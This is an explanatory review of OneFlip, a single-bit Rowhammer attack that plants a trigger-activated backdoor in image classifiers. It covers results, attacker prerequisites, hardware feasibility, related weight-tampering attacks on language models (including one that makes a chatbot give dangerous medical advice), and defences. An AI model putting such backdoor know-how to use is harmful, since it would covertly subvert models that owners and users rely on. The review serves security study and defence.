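Li and colleagues ran their main tests on four datasets, with a different classifier for each. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Each contains 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, all 32 pixels square. GTSRB, a German collection of traffic signs, has 43 classes, with about 39,000 training pictures and 12,000 test pictures. ImageNet's pictures are larger, at 224 pixels square, and the researchers used 50,000 of them to measure accuracy.

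The team trained the first three classifiers from scratch. For ImageNet, they used ViT-B-16, a ready-made vision transformer that comes with the machine-learning software PyTorch.

The attacker in these tests could use 1,024 ordinary pictures to choose a weight and design a trigger. Li and colleagues ran five independent trials and averaged the results over all classes, so the figures do not depend on a convenient choice of target. The finished models ran on two computers with Intel processors, one with 16 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and the other with four 8-gigabyte modules of newer DDR4 memory.

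### Accuracy and attack success

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy loss (points) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45 | 0.01 | 99.96 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 90.85 | 0.16 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96 | 0.05 | 99.93 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07 | 0.003 | 99.33 |

A loss of 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is one picture in 10,000. The largest loss, on GTSRB, is about 19 pictures in 12,000. An owner who watched the model's overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice either.

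The paper contains two small inconsistencies, neither of which changes the overall result. The ImageNet success rate is given as 99.33% in two places and 99.39% in a third. The smallest accuracy loss is 0.005 points in the summary but 0.003 in the detailed results.

In one of the altered models that Li and colleagues released with their code, flipping one bit raises a single weight from about 0.107 to 1.71. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, a difference of three pictures, and the trigger works every time.

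Some of the original models were not very accurate. Versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 adapted to small pictures do considerably better on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a poorly trained model might be easier to subvert. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on these better models, and on two further combinations of dataset and design:

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy loss (points) | Attack success rate (%) |
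|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adapted | 94.46 | 0.01 | 99.93 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16, adapted | 96.09 | 0.02 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 89.31 | 0.01 | 99.91 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 68.79 | 0.06 | 99.84 |

Better training did not protect the models. The more accurate GTSRB classifier was, if anything, slightly easier to attack than the original, with a higher attack success rate and a smaller loss of accuracy.

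### What the flip adds to the trigger

A strong enough trigger might fool an untouched classifier, so a high success rate alone does not prove that the flip matters. Li and colleagues therefore tested the trigger and the flip separately. Some test pictures already belong to the chosen class, so even an untouched model without a trigger would score above zero. The second column below gives that expected score, calculated from the number of classes.

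| Dataset | Expected with neither (%) | Trigger only (%) | Flip only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 14.26 | 10.24 | 99.96 |
| GTSRB | 2.3 | 4.57 | 3.27 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 99.93 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 99.33 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from combining the bit flip with the trigger. The flip alone raises the baseline by at most about one percentage point, and the trigger alone raises it by at most about four.

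Some bit-flip trojans do worse on this check. When Roy and colleagues tested their own method, ROBBIN, the trigger without any bit flips put 49% of pictures in the chosen class on a full-precision ResNet-20 and 62% on the 8-bit version. The flips raised these figures to 90% and 95%, so the trigger alone accounted for more than half of the success on both versions.

The trigger-only test still understates what an attacker could do without touching memory. Nobody designed OneFlip's trigger to fool the original model, but other patterns have exactly that purpose. A targeted universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that, added to any picture, pushes an unaltered classifier towards a chosen class. Li and colleagues designed such patterns with the same 1,024 pictures and compared the success rates:

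| Dataset | Universal pattern, no flip (%) | OneFlip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.15 | 99.96 |
| GTSRB | 28.54 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.38 | 99.93 |
| ImageNet | 56.28 | 99.33 |

By this measure, flipping the bit raises the attack's success rate by 43 to 71 percentage points. That is a large gain, but an attacker without access to memory still succeeded on more than half of the ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues tried only one method of designing universal patterns and did not compare how visible the two kinds of pattern were. A stronger method or a more conspicuous universal pattern might narrow the gap.

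Making OneFlip's trigger fainter weakened the activation it produced and left fewer usable weights, so Li and colleagues chose a compromise level of visibility and used it in all the main tests. Increasing the number of pictures available to the attacker from 32 to 4,096 had much less effect, strengthening the activation only slightly and leaving the trigger about as visible as before.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

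Li and colleagues compared OneFlip with three earlier attacks on the same four dataset-model pairs. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest average.

| Attack | Clean-accuracy loss (points) | Attack success rate (%) | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, adapted to 32 bits | 1.26 to 4.79 | 95.4 to 98.4 | 2,051 to 2,116 |
| TBA, adapted to 32 bits | 0.13 to 2.61 | Not applicable | 5,219 to 8,254 |
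| DeepVenom | Not applicable | 96.8 to 97.6 | 21 to 39 |
| OneFlip | 0.003 to 0.16 | 99.3 to 99.96 | 1 |

OneFlip's single flip, against several thousand for TBT and TBA, is less impressive than it looks, because those two attacks were designed for 8-bit models, where they need far fewer flips. Li and colleagues adapted both to floating-point weights themselves, to show how badly such searches transfer. The comparison does not show how far OneFlip improves on the best earlier attacks. It leaves out attacks that need fewer flips, such as ProFlip and HPT, which might have done better if adapted too.

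No earlier attack allowed a like-for-like comparison. TBA has no attack success rate because it uses no trigger. DeepVenom acts during fine-tuning, so there is no finished model whose accuracy could be measured before and after the attack.

OneFlip also took less computing time to prepare. On CIFAR-10 it needed 24 minutes, compared with about 4 hours for the adapted TBT and 21 hours for DeepVenom. Its relative advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where it took three days and the other two took about five. These times include choosing the weight and trigger, but not any work on the memory.

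### How selection affects the averages

The main results cover only combinations of weight and trigger that had already passed two tests on the attacker's 1,024 pictures. Li and colleagues discarded every weight whose flip lowered accuracy on those pictures by more than 0.1 percentage points, then every combination whose trigger failed on any of them. The averages therefore show that a combination that works on those pictures will almost always work on thousands more. They don't measure how often a weight chosen without these tests would work.

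A real attacker could select in the same way, so the procedure is reasonable, but it makes the results look slightly better on the attacker's pictures than elsewhere. On GTSRB, the average accuracy loss over the whole test set was 0.16 points, above the limit of 0.1. With 1,024 pictures, the limit allows one extra error, and a slightly harmful weight can pass by luck.

According to the released instructions, the attacker's 1,024 pictures for CIFAR-10 were also part of the test set, so about a tenth of the test pictures had been used to choose the weight and trigger. This overlap is poor practice, but it hardly affects the measured success rate of 99.96%. At that rate, the trigger fails on about four pictures in 10,000, and leaving out the attacker's pictures would lower the rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

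Li and colleagues report how many final-layer weights a suitable bit flip could raise above 1, before any testing. There were 789 among 5,120 on CIFAR-10 and 57,574 among 768,000 on ImageNet. The share was between 7 and 15% in all four models, and every class had at least 27 such weights. An attacker would therefore have candidates for any class, but some of them would fail the tests. Li and colleagues don't report how many weights pass both tests, which would be more useful to know.

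Li and colleagues say the separate tests of trigger and flip cover all weights that passed the accuracy test. Yet the figures for the two together are identical to the main results, which also required a perfect score on the attacker's pictures. Either every weight met that second requirement or the columns cover different sets of weights. The gap between 14% and almost 100% is too wide for this to change the conclusion.

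### Simulated and physical flips

Li and colleagues probably simulated nearly all of the bit flips in software. Their averages cover five trials and every class, and ImageNet alone has 1,000 classes, so flipping each bit in a physical memory chip would have been an enormous task. Their released code covers only the software stage, which they call "sufficient to validate our results".

Simulation is a sound way to measure what a flip does to a model, because a single flipped bit has the same effect on the model's answers whether a program or a faulty memory cell flipped it. But simulation cannot show how often an attacker would manage to flip only that bit.

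Li and colleagues found 22,918 weak memory cells on their two machines. Of these, 11,660 could change from 0 to 1 and 11,258 from 1 to 0. They also state that they reproduced existing techniques for flipping a chosen bit on both DDR3 and DDR4 memory. They do not report how many models they altered by physically flipping bits, how many attempts failed, or how accurate the altered models were.

To complete an attack, the attacker needs a weak cell that matches the target bit. If the 11,660 cells that change from 0 to 1 lie at random among the 32,768 bit positions in a page, the chance that either machine has a suitable cell for a particular weight is only about 30%. The attack becomes plausible because the attacker can choose among many weights, so the missing count of usable weights also matters for judging whether the attack is feasible on hardware.

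The supplement by Li et al. on SOLEFLIP, the team's one-bit attack on quantized models, reports the same 22,918 weak cells, with the same counts for each flip direction, so both papers evidently rely on one survey of the same machines.

### Tests by other researchers

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a full replication of OneFlip. The USENIX Security conference has a committee that checks authors' code and data. It awards the most demanding of its three badges when it obtains a paper's main results with the authors' own materials. This can catch mistakes and exaggerated claims, but it is not a new experiment. For OneFlip, the instructions to the committee cover only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and do not include flipping bits in real memory.

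The nearest thing to an outside replication comes from Roy and colleagues, who tried OneFlip on three DDR4 modules as a comparison for ROBBIN. They used CIFAR-10 and two full-precision models, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which originally classified 90.2% and 93.3% of test pictures correctly. With ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells, made by SK Hynix, OneFlip performed well. The other five combinations went badly:

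| Model | Memory module | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Micron | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-20 | Samsung | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| VGG-16 | SK Hynix | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| VGG-16 | Micron | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16 | Samsung | 66.7 | 70.1 |

Accuracy fell by 12 to 41 percentage points, which an owner would notice. Roy and colleagues blame the other weak cells that failed along with the intended one, especially those holding exponent or sign bits.

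These results deserve some caution, because Roy and colleagues were promoting a competing method. They gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same corner of the picture, whereas OneFlip normally adjusts its trigger's shape and strength. This may explain part of the lower success rate, but not the lost accuracy, which they measured on pictures without a trigger. They also used the same record of each module's weak cells for both methods, although extra flips are useful to ROBBIN and harmful to OneFlip.

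The teams' choice of memory probably explains much of their disagreement. Li and colleagues found fewer than 23,000 weak cells on two whole machines. Roy and colleagues found weak cells in 18,637 pages (7% of those examined) on their least vulnerable module and 159,719 pages (61%) on their most vulnerable. Memory that is more vulnerable to Rowhammer is more likely to have a weak cell where OneFlip needs one, but flipping only that bit is much harder.

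It is less clear why VGG-16 fared so badly even on the SK Hynix module. Roy and colleagues suggest that each page holds more weights when the model is larger, but a 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 full-precision weights regardless of model size.

### Graphics processors

Li and colleagues ran their models from a computer's main memory. Many large models run instead on a separate graphics processor (GPU), which copies the weights into its own memory. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) point out in *BridgeHammer* that a program on the main processor cannot reach that memory in the usual way.

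*BridgeHammer* is the closest published work to a OneFlip attack on a GPU. It targets integrated GPUs, which share main memory with the processor, and implants trojans in three full-precision classifiers. The trojans worked on 89 to 90% of pictures with the trigger, but accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report between 359 and 1,701 flips, but they count every flip in the pages they hammered, including those that contributed little, so a trojan might need fewer. Their experiment shows that weights in shared memory are vulnerable to bit flips, but it doesn't show that one flip is enough to implant a trojan there.

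Rowhammer also works on the memory of separate graphics cards. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. The attack cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. *GPUThor* (2026) reviews this attack and three later ones, whose uses included damaging models and taking control of the whole computer. All four produced far fewer bit flips than attacks on main memory. None of this work plants a trojan, and no one-bit trojan in a graphics card's own memory seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

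### Language models and other tasks

All of OneFlip's tests involved image classification, and software added the trigger to the image files. The tests did not include photographs of a printed trigger patch taken under changing light or from different angles. Li and colleagues expect the method to work for other classification tasks but have not tested any.

Several researchers have flipped single bits in language models. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes severe failures after one flip in a model's weight file, but no trigger. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* found that a flip can make a model give the same answer to many different questions. Accuracy sometimes hardly changed, which made the fault less obvious than a collapse. The study simulated its flips and did not target a particular answer, so it does not demonstrate a trojan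 either.

*CacheTrap* (2025) comes closer, with a trojan in a language model that needs only one bit flip. The flip is in the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results while it processes a text, rather than in a weight. The flip is also the trigger, so the attacker has to cause one each time the trojan is to act, whereas OneFlip's altered weight stays in memory.

Trojans that do change the weights of such models have needed more flips. *FlipVLA*, which attacks robot-control models, flips up to 68 bits in 16-bit weights. Its trigger makes the robot fail at its task but does not make it perform a movement the attacker chose. No published trojan yet appears to combine a language model, a single altered weight and a trigger in the input.

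## What must an attacker already have?

A OneFlip attacker must know the model's exact weights and be able to run a program on the same machine as the model. The attacker also needs some ordinary images to prepare the attack, memory in which the right bit can be flipped, and a way to give the model an image containing the trigger. An attacker may meet most of these conditions when a published model runs on a shared or personal computer, but usually not when a private model runs on its owner's own hardware.

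Security researchers call such assumptions a threat model. Li and colleagues use essentially the same one as five earlier inference-time attacks, including TBT and ProFlip. Their attacker doesn't need the training data or the training settings.

### Exact weights

The attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and exact weights. This is because the effect of a bit flip on a weight depends on the bits already stored there, and because the attacker uses a copy of the network to calculate a trigger that raises one particular activation.

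Anyone can obtain a copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Qiang Zeng, OneFlip's senior author, told SecurityWeek that the need for a copy is "easily satisfied" because large companies such as Meta and Google often release or sell their models. An app that runs its model on the user's phone also has to deliver the weights to the phone, where a determined attacker may be able to extract them.

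Many companies keep their models private, however, so an attacker would first have to steal the weights. Fine-tuning a published model also changes its weights, so the public copy no longer matches exactly. This protects the model only partly, because Li and colleagues could still make some of their attacks work after light retraining.

Two other attacks require less knowledge of the weights, but they reduce a model's accuracy rather than implant a trojan. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) considers an attacker who has recovered only some of a quantized classifier's weights. In one test, an attacker who knew 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to 50% with 20 bit flips.

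CoarseHammer, the attack in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, uses neither the weights nor any sample data, but the attacker must know the architecture and have a program on the same machine. On a real computer, it reduced the median accuracy of ten quantized models, four of them language models, to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. When the owner kept fine-tuning six of the smaller models during the attack, four of them still fell to random-guess accuracy in every run.

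These results don't carry over easily to OneFlip, because a trojan has to leave ordinary answers intact and respond to a trigger that fits one particular activation. The exact weights matter less to an attacker who only wants to ruin a model, since any sufficiently damaging flip will do. Zeng calls a trojan attack without knowledge of the weights an open challenge that his team intends to study.

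### A few ordinary pictures

The attacker needs ordinary images of the kind the model classifies, but they don't have to come from its training data. Li and colleagues used 1,024 in their main tests, although 32 worked almost as well for designing a trigger.

For the whole attack, 32 pictures may be too few, because the attacker also uses them to reject weights whose alteration would harm accuracy. Suppose a flip spoils 1% of the model's ordinary answers. In a sample of 32 pictures, it would cause no errors about 72% of the time, so the attacker would probably miss the problem. In a sample of 1,024, it would cause about ten errors, more than the one that Li and colleagues' limit allowed.

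Suitable pictures are easy to find for a classifier of traffic signs or everyday objects, since public collections contain many thousands. They are harder to find for a model that inspects parts on a private production line or reads an unusual type of medical scan, because the manufacturer or hospital may hold the only examples.

### A program on the same machine

Rowhammer disturbs neighbouring rows in a memory chip, so the attacker's program has to run on the computer that holds the model, which researchers call co-residence. The program needs no administrator rights. An attacker who had them could usually overwrite the weights directly, so Rowhammer is mainly useful to someone with ordinary access.

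An attacker could get onto the victim's machine through cloud computing, because providers often run several customers' programs on one physical machine. Roy and colleagues developed ROBBIN with this setting in mind, along with shared computers outside large data centres. They expect their attack to suit services that keep one model loaded for a long time on the same hardware, since the attacker can then survey the memory once and reuse the results.

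Researchers disagree about how easily a cloud customer can get onto the same machine as a chosen victim. Li and colleagues write that it "may be difficult to achieve", while *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* treats it as feasible with methods from earlier research. Neither team tested it on a commercial cloud.

On a desktop or phone, the attacker's program could arrive in an app or a web page. Zeng told SecurityWeek that a browser can run both the attacker's code and the AI system. Earlier researchers have produced Rowhammer flips with JavaScript and on phones, but those experiments did not involve OneFlip, and nobody appears to have planted a one-bit trojan from a browser.

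Dedicated hardware is harder to attack. If a company runs only its own software on its own machines, an attacker has to break in before they can use the memory fault. A separate graphics card is also harder to reach than main memory. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, considers the GPUHammer attack on such cards more relevant to shared systems, such as cloud gaming servers and AI training clusters, than to home computers.

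### Memory that can flip the right bit

The target bit has to be stored in a weak memory cell that flips in the needed direction, and such cells are sparse. Error-correcting memory makes a useful flip harder to produce, but Li and colleagues note that most consumer computers don't have it.

The attacker needs a suitable memory cell that flips without other cells flipping too. Tol and colleagues designed their trojan for quantized models to need at most one flip in any page of memory. When Roy and colleagues repeated the attack on their three memory modules, they recorded an average of two to 32 flips per page, depending on the model and module. The smaller model, ResNet-20, lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. VGG-16 lost less than two points, but its trojan worked on only about 63% of pictures with the trigger.

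Roy and colleagues also blame unwanted flips for OneFlip's poor results on most of the same hardware.

ROBBIN takes these extra flips into account. When Roy and colleagues tried a version that ignored them, its success rate could not exceed 50% without sacrificing accuracy, compared with about 90% for the full version.

However, ROBBIN needs many more flips than OneFlip, between 70 and 434 in the quantized models. It also reduces accuracy more. In a quantized ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the trojan worked on 97.7% of pictures with the trigger, but accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points. OneFlip's largest average loss in software was 0.16 points. ROBBIN depends less on a lucky match between model and memory, but an attentive owner could notice it more easily. The attacker still needs the exact weights, co-residence and a detailed record of the weak cells in the victim's memory.

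### A picture with the trigger

The attacker still has to give the altered model a picture with the trigger. This is easy if the model belongs to an online service that accepts pictures from the public, because the attacker can upload one with the trigger added. It is much harder if all the pictures come from a trusted source, such as a hospital's own scanner.

To attack a car, an attacker would have to put a physical patch where the car's camera can see it, which Li and colleagues did not test. They acknowledge that filtering suspicious inputs could make the attack harder.

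The trigger also has to arrive while the altered weights are still in use. As Roy and colleagues point out, reloading the model from disk restores the original weights, so the attacker would have to flip the bit again. The trojan would be permanent only if the flip happened near the end of training, before the developer saved the finished model, but OneFlip normally targets a model already in service.

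### How great is the practical risk?

In the ethics section of their paper, Li and colleagues conclude that "the practical risk remains low" because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may find it difficult to run a program on the same machine as the model. Zeng, a co-author, later told SecurityWeek that the risk is "high if the attacker has moderate resources/knowledge".

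The paper's statement is about how likely real-world harm is overall, while Zeng's is about an attacker who already has some means. But they also conflict, because Zeng relies on the same two conditions as the paper and argues that they are fairly easy to meet, citing published models, shared cloud machines and browsers. George Mason University takes a position between the two, describing the attack as remarkably simple but adding that it will not necessarily "run rampant".

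Neither statement rests on a measurement. Li and colleagues did not count how many deployed models use unmodified published weights, or try to reach a chosen victim's machine in a commercial cloud. Zeng's examples show that the conditions can be met, but not how often they are met together. The setting may also have influenced each statement's emphasis, since an ethics section has to justify publishing an attack and a researcher giving a press interview has a reason to stress the attack's importance.

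Both statements also omit the memory. Zeng told SecurityWeek that the team's released code can automate much of the attack once his two conditions are met. That code chooses the bit and designs the trigger, but it does not flip the bit in a memory chip, the step Roy and colleagues found hardest.

The conditions combine differently from one setting to another. Nobody appears to have surveyed how often they hold, so the entries below are rough judgements:

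| Setting | Exact weights | Attacker's program on the machine | Error-correcting memory | Picture with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private model on its owner's servers | Only if stolen | Only after a break-in | Usually | Easy if the public can upload pictures |
| Published model on a shared cloud server | Available, unless the owner fine-tunes it | Possible | Usually | Easy if the public can upload pictures |
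| Published model on a desktop or phone | Available, unless the owner fine-tunes it | Possible through an app or web page | Seldom | Depends on where the pictures come from |
| Model in a car | Only if published or extracted | Difficult | Varies | Needs a physical patch, which is untested |

No setting in the table makes every condition easy to meet. Shared servers give an attacker the best chance of running a program on the same machine as a valuable model, but they usually have error-correcting memory. Desktops and phones rarely have it, but an attack on one affects only that device.

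"Low" is therefore the better description for most deployed models. Zeng's "high" is plausible for an unmodified published model running on a shared machine with vulnerable, unprotected memory. Even then, Roy and colleagues' results suggest that many attempts would damage the model enough for its owner to notice.

### Changing weights without a memory fault

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated another way to change a model's weights while it is running. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes an attack through firmware, the built-in software that operates a device, and other software that controls the computer. Unlike OneFlip, this attack does not use Rowhammer or depend on weak memory cells. The attacker needs control of a component that can already change the computer's memory.

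According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers remotely changed a language model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it.

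The attacker needs considerable access beforehand. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, the attacker could start from either a data processing unit (a separate processor that handles tasks such as network traffic for a server) or the controller administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain protections must also be switched off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change programs and data in the machine's memory.

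Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware protection, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA, whose computing platform the researchers used, was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson said the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. This is compatible with Eclypsium's account, because the attack works only when certain protections are disabled. Eclypsium adds that security controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. The practical risk therefore depends on how many operators leave these protections off, and the press reports give no figure for that.

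A check that examines the model only when it loads would miss both OneFlip and the demonstrated attack. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that an attacker can alter weights after "the normal verification steps have completed". The demonstration does not make OneFlip more likely to succeed.

### Use outside the laboratory

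Li and colleagues and Roy and colleagues report no confirmed use of OneFlip outside a laboratory, and neither does the press coverage of OneFlip or Eclypsium. SecurityWeek suggests that highly capable state attackers could already be using OneFlip, but offers no evidence. It considers financially motivated criminals less likely to try it, because they prefer easier targets with a better return.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because an investigator who examined only the file on disk after an accident would find the original weights.

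## Can the trojan be noticed in the model's behaviour or removed by changing the model?

An owner who simply uses the altered model will see almost no sign of the trojan. Li and colleagues describe OneFlip as resilient to the usual defences against trojans, but retraining is the only one they measured. Other researchers have designed defences specifically for bit flips. One of these, ObfusBFA, stopped OneFlip in a test by its own designers, but most of the others have been tested only against attacks that visibly damage a model.

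### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Neural Cleanse is a method for finding a trojan without knowing its trigger. It relies on the shortcut that a trojan creates to one class. Making a normal classifier label every picture as a speed-limit sign takes large changes to each picture, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a trojan for that class.

For each class, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model put any picture in that class. It measures a pattern's size by adding up the changes to all the pixels, then looks for a class whose pattern is much smaller than the others. It judges the difference using the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Suppose the patterns for ten classes have a median size of 100 and a median absolute deviation of 8. A pattern of size 20 is then ten deviations below the median, and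 the scan flags its class as the probable target of a trojan. The owner would normally then train the model further to remove the trojan.

A scan before deployment cannot find OneFlip's trojan, because the attacker implants it later, at inference time. Li and colleagues therefore call the attack "practically immune" to such defences. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about bit-flip attacks in general.

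An owner can also scan a model while it is running. Li and colleagues argue that owners would do so only periodically, that an attacker could flip the bit between two scans, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. But the altered weight stays in memory until something overwrites it, so the attacker is safe only until the next scan. The computation required is a more serious obstacle, because Neural Cleanse has to search for a separate pattern for every class, which means 1,000 searches for an ImageNet classifier.

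Li and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on an altered model, so nobody knows whether that next scan would find the trojan. OneFlip's trigger is fairly faint and works on nearly every picture, which is the kind of shortcut Neural Cleanse looks for. But universal patterns designed for unaltered classifiers, without any bit flip, already worked on 28 to 56% of pictures, so the altered class might not stand out from the rest. Anyone could test this without vulnerable memory, because Li and colleagues have released examples of altered models.

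### Filtering the pictures

A filter can reject incoming pictures that seem to contain a trigger, however late the attacker planted the trojan. Li and colleagues concede that filters "may pose a challenge", because an attacker using OneFlip must give the running model a picture containing the trigger.

Li and colleagues argue that a less conspicuous trigger could get past a filter, but they did not test any filters. Their results suggest that such a trigger would weaken the attack, since fainter triggers produced weaker activations and left fewer usable weights. A filter could examine activations as well as pixels, though they did not test this either. The trigger has to push one unit's activation far above its usual level, which might be easier to recognise than a faint pattern in a picture.

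### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the weights, so an attacker who planned the attack on the old weights no longer knows exactly what the memory holds. Li and colleagues trained their four models for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adjusting the weights in small steps. They then attacked the retrained models using the weights and triggers they had selected for the old models, with some adaptation to the change.

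| Dataset | Trigger alone, original model (%) | Average success after retraining (%) | Best combination after retraining (%) | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.26 | 13.29 | 99.88 | 87.45 | 86.49 |
| GTSRB | 4.57 | 5.23 | 99.06 | 90.85 | 90.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 99.93 | 74.96 | 75.27 |
| ImageNet | 0.65 | 2.15 | 98.89 | 81.07 | 79.63 |

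Before retraining, the attack success rate averaged over all combinations of weight and trigger was above 99% on every dataset. After retraining, it was about 13, 5, 1 and 2% on the four datasets, close to what the trigger achieves on a model with no flipped bit. On CIFAR-10, about ten of the 13 percentage points come from images that already belong to the target class. Almost all of the drop happened in the first epoch, and the next four changed the averages by less than 0.1 percentage points.

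The maximum is the result of the single best combination, which still worked on about 99% of pictures, so retraining does not stop every possible attack. But Li and colleagues found that combination by measuring all of them on the retrained model. An attacker who has only the old weights can't do this, and a blind choice would seldom succeed. The average for the ImageNet combinations was about 2%, and it would have been about 10% if even one in ten still worked. An attacker who obtained the new weights could prepare the whole attack again.

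The averages may make retraining look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues describe the adapted attack in two slightly different ways, and on one reading the averages exclude the flip originally planned for each weight. If so, they are little evidence of whether the original plan still worked. The triggers certainly survived retraining. On CIFAR-10, the activation they produced changed by at most 0.003 on average, and on ImageNet by at most about 0.9.

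Li and colleagues retrained clean models and then attacked them, so this experiment also tests prevention and does not show whether further training would remove an existing trojan. An owner who suspects a trojan can more easily reload the model from an intact file. Retraining requires the training data, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on ImageNet, whereas the trojan itself had lowered it by 0.01 points or less on both.

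### Decoys

Some defences exploit the way attackers search for bits. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) adds decoys to a model. Many attackers look for weights with large gradients, and a weight's gradient grows with the activation it multiplies. The defender therefore picks a few units and, for example, doubles their activations and halves the weights that multiply them. The products stay the same, so the model's answers hardly change, but the halved weights now have larger gradients and attract the attacker.

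The system only has to guard these decoy weights, which make up about 0.5% of the weights in one of the models, ResNet-34. It regularly adds them up and compares the total with the original total. If the two differ, it restores the damaged weights from a protected copy.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five image classifiers and a speech recogniser, all with 8-bit weights. They report that it missed almost no attacks. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, it added 0.69 milliseconds to an inference time of 14 milliseconds, and 99 kilobytes to a model of 22 megabytes.

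None of the three attacks they tested was a trojan. Two, including DeepHammer, reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The third, T-BFA, is stealthier and makes the model misclassify one class as another without affecting the rest. But it has no trigger, so ordinary pictures of the affected class are misclassified, and an owner who checked that class would notice.

OneFlip would probably not target the decoys, because it doesn't choose its weight by searching for large gradients. The decoys are also less effective in full-precision models. A flip changes an integer weight by a fixed amount, so doubling the activation doubles the damage, but an exponent flip multiplies the weight. For example, if a weight of 0.8 has an activation of 1, a flip that doubles the weight adds 0.8 to the score. If the defender changes the weight to 0.4 and the activation to 2, the same doubling still adds 0.8.

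A single flip also gives the defender only one chance to detect the attack. An attack that needs 13 flips is detected if any of them lands on a decoy. If OneFlip chose its weight independently of the decoys, and decoys made up 0.5% of the weights it could choose from, it would hit a decoy in about one of every 200 attacks.

### Moving the weights

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2026) instead hides where the weights are in memory. When the model loads, the software adds a random number of dummy units, whose weights are zero, and dummy layers, which pass on their input unchanged. These don't affect the model's answers, but they take up memory, so the real weights after them move to new places.

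For example, the final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has 512 weights for each class, and typical software stores them one class after another. The sixth class therefore begins at weight 2,561. If the defence adds three dummy units to the layer before, each class has 515 weights, and the sixth begins at weight 2,576. An attacker who flips a bit at the old location then changes a different weight. This usually does little harm, and the trigger no longer raises the activation that the changed weight multiplies.

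This is the only defence discussed here that its designers tested on OneFlip, which flips a single bit and barely affects ordinary behaviour. The defence cut OneFlip's success rate from 100% to zero on ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and VGG-16. Yan and colleagues also tested it against TBT on five models, where it cut the success rate from between 77 and 100% to no more than about 8%. It changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. It increased running time by 6.6% on ResNet-20, and the increase grows with the number of dummies.

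A success rate of exactly zero is surprising. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger alone put 14% of pictures in the chosen class, about four percentage points more than belonged there. Yan and colleagues may have counted successes differently. They also used only part of the test set, and a small sample can miss rare successes.

The result also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the new layout. Yan and colleagues did test attackers who know how the defence works and flip additional bits to compensate. Three other targeted attacks succeeded at most 23% of the time in those tests, but the results don't include OneFlip, which would be the more interesting case because its designers present the single flip as its main advantage.

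Yan and colleagues suggest changing the layout periodically, for instance every ten minutes, to limit what an attacker could learn about it. They consider this frequent enough because flipping bits with Rowhammer can take hours. However, Liu and colleagues cite a DeepHammer attack that ruined a model within 66 seconds. The longer estimate may include surveying the memory for weak cells, which an attacker can do beforehand. Ten minutes may therefore be too long, although an attacker would still have to discover each new layout before using it.

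### Leaving before the final layer

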